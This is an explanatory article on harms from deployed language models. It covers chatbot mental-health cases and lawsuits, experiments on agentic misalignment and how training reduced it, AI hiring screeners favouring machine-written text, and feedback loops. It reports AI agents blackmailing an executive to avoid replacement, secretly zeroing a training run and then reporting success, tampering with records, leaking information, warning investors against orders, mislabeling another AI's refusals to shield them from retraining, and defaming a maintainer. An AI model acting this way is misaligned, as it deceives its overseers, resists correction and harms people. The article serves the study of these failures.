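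In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes meant to address risks that emerge gradually and aren't obvious from any single message.

### Benefits and doubts about causation

OpenAI's estimates do not show that ChatGPT causes crises. About 5% of US adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Some presumably turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress and nobody else is awake.

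Some people who talk to chatbots about personal problems may benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among those with depression who used it, a much larger improvement than in the control group. But the control group was on a waiting list and got no treatment, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. A general-purpose model that people use alone lacks this supervision and isn't designed for therapy.

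The evidence for less specialized products is weaker. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This would matter a great deal if true of even a fraction of them, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on people who had chosen to keep using the app.

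Assigning people to different kinds of conversation is a better way to study cause and effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues did this with 981 adults over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, whatever kind of conversation they were assigned. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse.

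Average effects are also poor evidence about rare, severe harms. A chatbot could make most of its users slightly less lonely and still make a few people's delusions much worse. A four-week trial with a thousand participants would probably not detect this. At OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of psychosis or mania, fewer than one person in a group that size would be expected to show them in a given week.

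### The lawsuits

Courts now have to consider causation separately for each person. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety tests. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Microsoft is also a defendant.

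The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His family blames ChatGPT and accuses OpenAI of having released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

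Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. The two sides disagree about whether his conversations were an attack on the safeguards or the kind of use a developer should have expected from a teenager in distress. The hundred referrals don't settle this, since OpenAI's own August statement described how a model could give the right referral early in a conversation and a harmful answer much later.

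A more recent suit describes a gradual change in use. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT acted as a philosophical mentor and romanticized death. He died by suicide in April 2026, at 15.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had filed a similar one in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This could spare them some of the difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

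In the California cases, a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families say that design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, as a product for the purposes of a similar suit, because the allegations concerned specific design features. That reasoning helps plaintiffs who can point to a developer's choice, such as a memory feature, but it may help less when the complaint is about a single terrible reply, since no programmer wrote it.

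## From answering questions to acting with tools

In a chat, a model does harm mostly through a person who reads its reply and acts on it. An agent can send an email, delete a file or publish a post itself. Developers often build both kinds of product on the same model, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the good behavior a model has learned in conversation often carries over only partly to its use of tools.

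### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five models with public weights on matched requests. Each harmful request came in a plain chat version and a version that gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade or starting a wire transfer. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for instance if a call skipped a required approval. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

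The tool versions named particular tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference. A safety reminder in the standing instructions cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

More capable models have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with manipulative prompts. All six sometimes refused in words while attempting the action they were refusing. One model queried and exported clinical data while telling the user that it had to follow data protection rules, so anyone who checked only the reply would have counted the case as a success.

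### The blackmail test

The best-known tests of how agents behave under pressure used entirely fictional scenarios and involved no real people. When Anthropic published them in 2025, it said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

In the main scenario, a model plays Alex, an agent that reads all of a company's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that the company is moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex with another model later that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

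The researchers deliberately closed off other options, so these figures don't show how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. The models could still have accepted being replaced. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

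### Why chat training wasn't enough

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to explain and fix this behavior in Anthropic's models. They mostly used three simulated tests, which gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They considered several explanations, including that alignment training had accidentally rewarded bad conduct or that training for other abilities had a harmful side effect. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the alignment training. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

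The proposed explanation is that the model learns about AIs that scheme against people from science fiction in its pre-training text. Alignment training teaches it to play Claude instead, but only in the situations that the training covers. A company inbox containing a secret affair and a deadline is unlike those situations and resembles the opening of a thriller, so the model falls back on its pre-training and continues the story as an AI character in a thriller might. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a general theory of assistants as characters that a model plays. The theory also fits the drift that Lu and colleagues found in emotional conversations.

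Kutasov and colleagues found support for this in a cancer-research version of the sabotage test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Since the name doesn't change what is right or wrong in the scenario, the difference suggests that some of the model's good conduct was tied to the Claude character rather than to the situation.

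The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations directly. They trained a base model (one that has had only pre-training) on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it general chat training. A comparison model got only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

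### How far the explanation holds

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) separately found a similar effect in much smaller models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and had them choose between a good and a bad action for an AI in thousands of short scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. After both were given the same alignment training and told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

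One result from Tice and colleagues does not fit the theory well. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave slightly worse at first, but after alignment training it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* casts more doubt on the approach. When OpenAI trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents, the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agents. But the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues got from documents about the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, working with some of the same researchers, also used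 documents that discuss a model's rules to substantially reduce misbehavior by agents. The content of the documents may explain the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes their stories work.

It is also too early to rule out harmful side effects from teaching models to act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues partly rejected that explanation because their models kept improving during reinforcement learning. But their experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show what happens when a model is trained mostly on coding or office work.

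Other researchers have found such side effects. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models on harmless web and coding tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless records of tool use. Before fine-tuning, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs of one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios. That rose to 15.5% with records written by Gemini and 11.0% with records written by Claude, but only to 7.3% with a public set of tool-use examples. This was one model in one scenario, but it suggests that developers can't close the gap in alignment training simply by adding examples of tool use. That gap is still the best-supported explanation for Claude 4's misbehavior, though other models may have misbehaved for other reasons.

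### What repaired it

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it avoided those means. Training on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misbehavior across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

They got much better results by changing how the examples explained the choice. When generating the answers, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to. The best version reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

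A quite different dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as those 85 million. It consists of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice without using tools. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold because that decision belongs to the people who run the grid, but it suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

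Most of the benefit depended on a final editing step, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. So a model may learn little from advice about ethics that reaches an acceptable conclusion carelessly.

Tool definitions also helped, even when the model had no use for the tools. The researchers took chat exercises in which a user asks for something harmful, kept the user's request the same, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied standing instructions. Mixing these exercises into the training produced a small but significant improvement on the agent tests. Because the tools and instructions changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed. A plausible explanation is that the model had partly learned to associate good behavior with prompts that looked like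 simple chats, and the added variety weakened that association.

### A good score on a familiar test

Another advantage of the advice conversations is that they don't resemble the tests. The blackmail scenario matters because it represents a much larger class of situations in which an agent has a goal, an opportunity to misbehave and little supervision. If a developer trains a model on near copies of the scenario, the score can improve while the model behaves much the same in the rest of that class, so that the test no longer detects the problem.

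This seems to have happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such copies. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models did. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests.

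Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agent tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out situations in which the model would still take harmful action on its own. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, so the methods may work less well on more capable ones or at other companies. The methods also don't replace good reinforcement learning, since they wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

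### New settings in summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), shows why that caution was justified. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, invented new settings and searched them for harmful behavior. As before, everything was simulated. An automated auditor played the people and computer systems around the agent, and another model classified the agent's actions.

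In one scenario, an AI company wants to train a model in a way the agent has objected to on AI welfare grounds. In another, the founder of a failing startup has paid himself $35,000 and wants help tidying up the company's records. In a third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and its managers tell the agent to drop the matter. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which some of the models took particular actions.

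| Model | Secretly altered the training run | Openly interfered with it without permission | Tampered with the startup's records | Leaked the safety information itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In one run, Gemini replaced the data for the disputed training step with zeros, so that the step would have no effect, and then reported that the job had completed successfully. It disclosed this only when the project lead asked directly about changes missing from the report. The other models almost always told the team when they interfered, which is much less dangerous because people can then reverse the change.

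The startup case involves a more ordinary failure. GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In other runs it recognized the fraud and sometimes refused to continue, but in one it warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues regard the warning as a failure too, because an agent that has misread the situation could seriously harm an innocent person.

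Claude Opus 4.5 never leaked the safety information itself in the 20 runs, but in an earlier version of the scenario it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers. The leaking column does not include this result.

In a fourth experiment, models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt said that the opposite label would have that effect. Offering an explicit option to decline reduced the 85.6% rate to 4.4%. Models from other companies rarely mislabeled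 in this way, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

These numbers can't be used to rank models in general. The researchers looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model fail. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also output text saying that it might be in a test. But Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after improving its alignment training, still tampered with records in 8 of 20 runs. Progress on the blackmail test evidently didn't guarantee good behavior in a different office scenario.

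### An agent and a volunteer

The best-documented case from real use began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The rejection was routine. The project requires a person to take responsibility for new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

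Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects. In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

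The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a model broad permissions and leave it working on their computers. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The AI Incident Database reprints Shambaugh's post about this, which quotes the operator's account at length.

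The operator claimed to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The operator supervised it day to day with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running.

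The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to harass anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when two of the most combative lines had appeared.

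The only source for all of this is an anonymous person who has a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He favored the first explanation partly because the research was done quickly and the activity continued for 59 hours without a break. If the operator ordered the attack, this is mainly a case of deliberate misuse.

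We also don't know which model wrote the post, because the operator switched among several from different companies. We therefore can't say whether the model fell back on expectations from pre-training or simply followed the personality file. The switching also meant that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

Tools can increase the harm a model does even if it produces bad text no more often than before. If a chat model had written an angry draft about Shambaugh, a person would have had to decide whether to post it, but this agent could publish the draft as soon as it had written it.

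Agents have also done harm outside their developer's systems during testing. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### A context change or a new product?

Claude 4's failure was closer to a defect in a new product than to the result of an unforeseen change in how people used it. Anthropic was preparing the model to use tools, but its alignment training still assumed a conversation, so the mismatch existed at release. Anthropic knew the model would be used as an agent. It tested the model in that role and reported the blackmail result in the documentation it published at the release. The context of use changed afterward, as agents became a larger share of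 what people did with models.

The matplotlib case fits the idea better. By Shambaugh's account, OpenClaw had come out only about two weeks earlier. Any model already on the market had gone through its release tests before people could run it in OpenClaw, with a personality file the model could rewrite. Like the patients in the medical match, Shambaugh was affected by a system he had never used. But the case doesn't meet the 1996 definition of bias, because harm to one maintainer isn't a systematic disadvantage to a group.

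A developer can't test its model with every program that someone may write, but it can test the kinds of action that such programs make possible, especially those that are hard to undo, such as publishing, paying and deleting. Once a developer trains a model to use tools and sells it for that purpose, agent use is part of the intended context. The model's good record in chat is then weak evidence of safety, as Gupta and colleagues' results show.

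The same reasoning applies to a deployer that connects an existing chat model to its email or payment system. For the model's developer this may be a context change, but the deployer has made a new product and is the only party that knows what it can do. A hobbyist can't be expected to run thousands of simulations. In the matplotlib case, though, the agent's operator only needed to read each post before it went online, and had told the agent not to ask.

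## When people and institutions adapt to the model

In most of the cases so far, the context changed for reasons that had little to do with the model, such as a legislature moving a deadline or people finding a new use for a chatbot. But a model can also cause the change. People learn what gets good results from the model and adjust what they write or do, and the model then receives inputs it helped to create.

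Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article gives an early example from the 1960s, when many people shared one computer. The scheduler, which Fernando Corbató's group designed at MIT, ran each new command for a short burst. A job that didn't finish in that time joined a queue for longer jobs, and the machine returned to it only when no new commands were waiting. This suited people who were editing text, but on a busy day a long calculation could wait for hours. Some users learned to stop a long job and restart it, so that the scheduler treated it as new and gave it priority. They got ahead of users who didn't know the trick, even though the scheduler itself hadn't changed.

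### Do models prefer machine-written text?

Hiring may now contain a similar loop. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues note in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) that employers use language models to screen applications and that most job seekers report using AI tools to prepare them. If the screening models favor machine-written text, applicants have a reason to use AI tools whether or not the tools make them better candidates.

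The best-known evidence of such a preference comes from outside hiring. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose which item to recommend from pairs of one human-written and one machine-written description, shown in both orders. To check whether the machine-written text was simply better, the researchers gave the same choice to human assistants who didn't know who had written what.

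| Text by GPT-4 | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 assistants, six for each kind of text. The gap also disappeared for film summaries written by the weaker GPT-3.5. People may also distrust slick advertising for good reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing.

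*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether models prefer their own text in particular or machine-written text in general. The shared preference for machine-written text was far larger than the preference for their own. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than each writer's general appeal and each chooser's habits would predict, which is within the range of chance. The data could reliably reveal only an own-model preference of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist.

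In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use and had each model rewrite only the opening summary. The model then chose between its own summary and the original. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models still favored their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that the model picks its own summary about 91% of the time and the original 9%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 also tended to choose their own summaries even when human annotators thought the original was better. The preference was weaker, but did not disappear, when the models had only polished the applicant's own words.

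In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote for themselves. Telling the screener to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 61 points and Llama's from 79 to 30. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. However, because the two small models can outvote the stronger main model, the panel may also be worse at recognizing good candidates.

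The models in the head-to-head comparisons saw only the summaries, and the preference seems to matter less when a screener has more information. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and had nine models score the letters from 1 to 10. Letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above average when the screeners saw only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 points when they also saw the CV.

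The researchers then gave the stronger half of the candidates letters from one model and the weaker half letters from another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates' letters came from a small free model and the weaker candidates' letters came from DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the two or so that scoring noise displaces anyway. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't show what happens to someone who doesn't use AI.

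### A hundred applicants for twenty places

Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for 20 places. The screener always ranks machine-polished applications above the others and chooses at random within each group.

| Applicants who use the tool | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 0% |
| 90 | 22% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

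When nobody uses the tool, or everybody does, each applicant has a 20% chance. When 40 of the 100 applicants use it, all 20 places go to users and the other 60 applicants have no chance. The screener is the same in every case, so nobody could tell from the model alone how many people it disadvantages. Testing it on résumés written before the tool existed would not reveal the problem.

Once 20 people use the tool, nobody can get a place without it, so everyone else has a strong reason to adopt it. If they all do, everyone has the same chance as at the start and is worse off by whatever the tool cost. A real preference would be milder. If 50 people used the tool and it made them 60% more likely to get a place than non-users, a user's chance would be about 25% and a non-user's about 15%.

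This disadvantage to some job applicants fits the 1996 definition of emergent bias better than most failures of general-purpose models do. It is systematic, it arises only in use, and a person's choice of writing software is a poor reason to deny them a job unless the job involves using that software. The applicants who lose out may be those who can't afford a good model or who followed an instruction to write the application themselves.

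These studies of screening are all experiments, and none followed a real employer's language-model screener. The applicants' side of the loop is better documented. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with their bid. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted success.

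Universal adoption can also do harm when applicants differ in ability, because identical polish makes the better ones harder to find. The example leaves out this harm because it assumes that everyone is equally good. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without informative proposals, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They simulated these figures, but they observed the loss of value on Freelancer.com.

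### Performative prediction

The general theory of such loops treats them as a kind of distribution shift, one that happens in response to a model's deployment, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) puts it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results when people respond to a model with parameters *θ*. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*, its performative risk is

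PR(*θ*) = the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The parameters appear twice because they affect both the model's answers and the cases it receives. People usually respond to a shift in the data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that arose under the old one, release it and repeat. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data that arises under it.

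Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Their mathematics for a biased coin can provide a numerical illustration. Suppose one group of borrowers defaults 70% of the time at ordinary interest rates, and the extra interest adds a quarter of a percentage point to that default rate for every point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. The first model predicts 70%, and the default rate becomes 75%. The retrained model predicts 75%, and the default rate becomes 76.25%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at about 76.7%.

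At that point retraining no longer changes the model, and the bank's predictions are perfectly calibrated, but these borrowers default more often than they would have without the model. The model with the lowest performative risk is even worse for them. If another group defaults 30% of the time and responds in the mirror-image way, that model predicts 90% for the first group, whose true rate then rises to 80%. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error is lower than at the stable point (0.170 compared with 0.179) because the model has made people's behavior more predictable.

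Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. First, the error must vary smoothly with the parameters and the data, with a constant *β* limiting how abruptly its slope can change. Second, the error must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least *γ* everywhere and so has one minimum. Third, the data must not shift too much in response to the model, which requires *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters.

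If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 therefore makes every outcome 1. After retraining on those outcomes, the model predicts 1, which makes every outcome 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. If the error also changes no faster than some rate *L* as the data change, every stable point lies within 2*Lε*/*γ* of the model with the lowest performative risk. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where stable points are arbitrarily far from the best result, and others where retraining converges to the worst model available.

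The theorem offers little reassurance about language models because it assumes that a model's error is strongly convex in its weights, which isn't true of large neural networks. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, but job seekers may take years to adapt to a screener, so the inputs can keep changing while the model stays fixed. Developers do run retraining loops, as when OpenAI used ratings of one version of ChatGPT to train the next. But Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory only in a simulation of loan applicants.

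### Agents that read their own output

A loop can also form inside one deployment, when an agent's output becomes part of its later input. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described an agent whose goal was to increase engagement on Twitter. It could retrieve its earlier posts and made new ones more controversial, which increased both engagement and toxicity. Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking, because the agent found a harmful way to score well without any change to its weights.

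Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, which gives the loop more time to develop. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a developer's assistant writes a script to check whether a service is running and saves a note on how to do it. When someone asks for the check weeks later, the agent follows its note and exposes passwords, even though nobody attacked it and each step looked routine.

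It is hard to show that memory causes such failures, because the material an agent handles can also change over time. The researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an identical agent without memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

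To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and gave every copy the same test requests. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the same model behaved safely without the memory. For agents that use tools, they planted fake credentials and checked whether the agents leaked them. Memory-induced violations generally became more common as memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents like OpenClaw. The amount and content of the stored material mattered more than its order. Many of the test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice.

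*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a related experiment, in which agents that remembered past successes began to seek good feedback at the user's expense. Without memory, none of the models did anything unsafe in that test. There is much less evidence from real use. The personality file of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, may be an example, but nobody has established that the agent itself wrote the file's most combative lines.

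### Many employers, one model

Institutions adapt too, often by buying the same product as everyone else. An applicant whom a screener rejects for no good reason loses one job if only one employer uses it, but can be kept out of work if every employer does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

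Such exclusion has been hard to study because few researchers can follow one applicant across several employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

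When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each of them, which suggests that the rejections weren't simply due to some people being unsuited to any of these jobs. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

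The overall figures also hid larger racial differences in some positions. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is well above four-fifths, the level below which US regulators see a warning sign. But in about 11% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

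This evidence comes directly from real use, but it is about small models that score games. Employers that share a language model can give it different instructions, which might make their decisions less alike. Some of the model's errors may also vary by chance. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them usually chose the weaker one when it came second. This is unfair to the applicant who comes first, but if employers shuffle applications, that won't be the same person every time.

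Buying screening models from different companies may not produce very different rankings. Pagan and colleagues' nine screeners, from several developers, ranked candidates almost identically, with an average correlation above 0.9. Part of that agreement comes from the study's design, which deliberately mixed strong candidates with clearly weaker ones. But if models from different companies also favor machine-written text, an applicant who writes without AI help could be at a disadvantage with all of them.

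## What tests before release can and cannot foresee

Products built on language models often pass their tests and fail later. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites VentureBeat surveys in which roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped such a product or feature within the past year. The surveys count every kind of failure, including ordinary bugs. Some of these companies presumably tested carelessly, but even careful testing has a statistical limit.

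### How much a clean test proves

If a developer tests a model on *n* randomly chosen conversations and the true rate of misbehavior is *r*, the chance of finding no misbehavior is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A test that finds no misbehavior therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, finding none in 3,000 conversations rules out rates above 1 in 1,000, and ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations. If the grader (the model that labels misbehavior) catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles.

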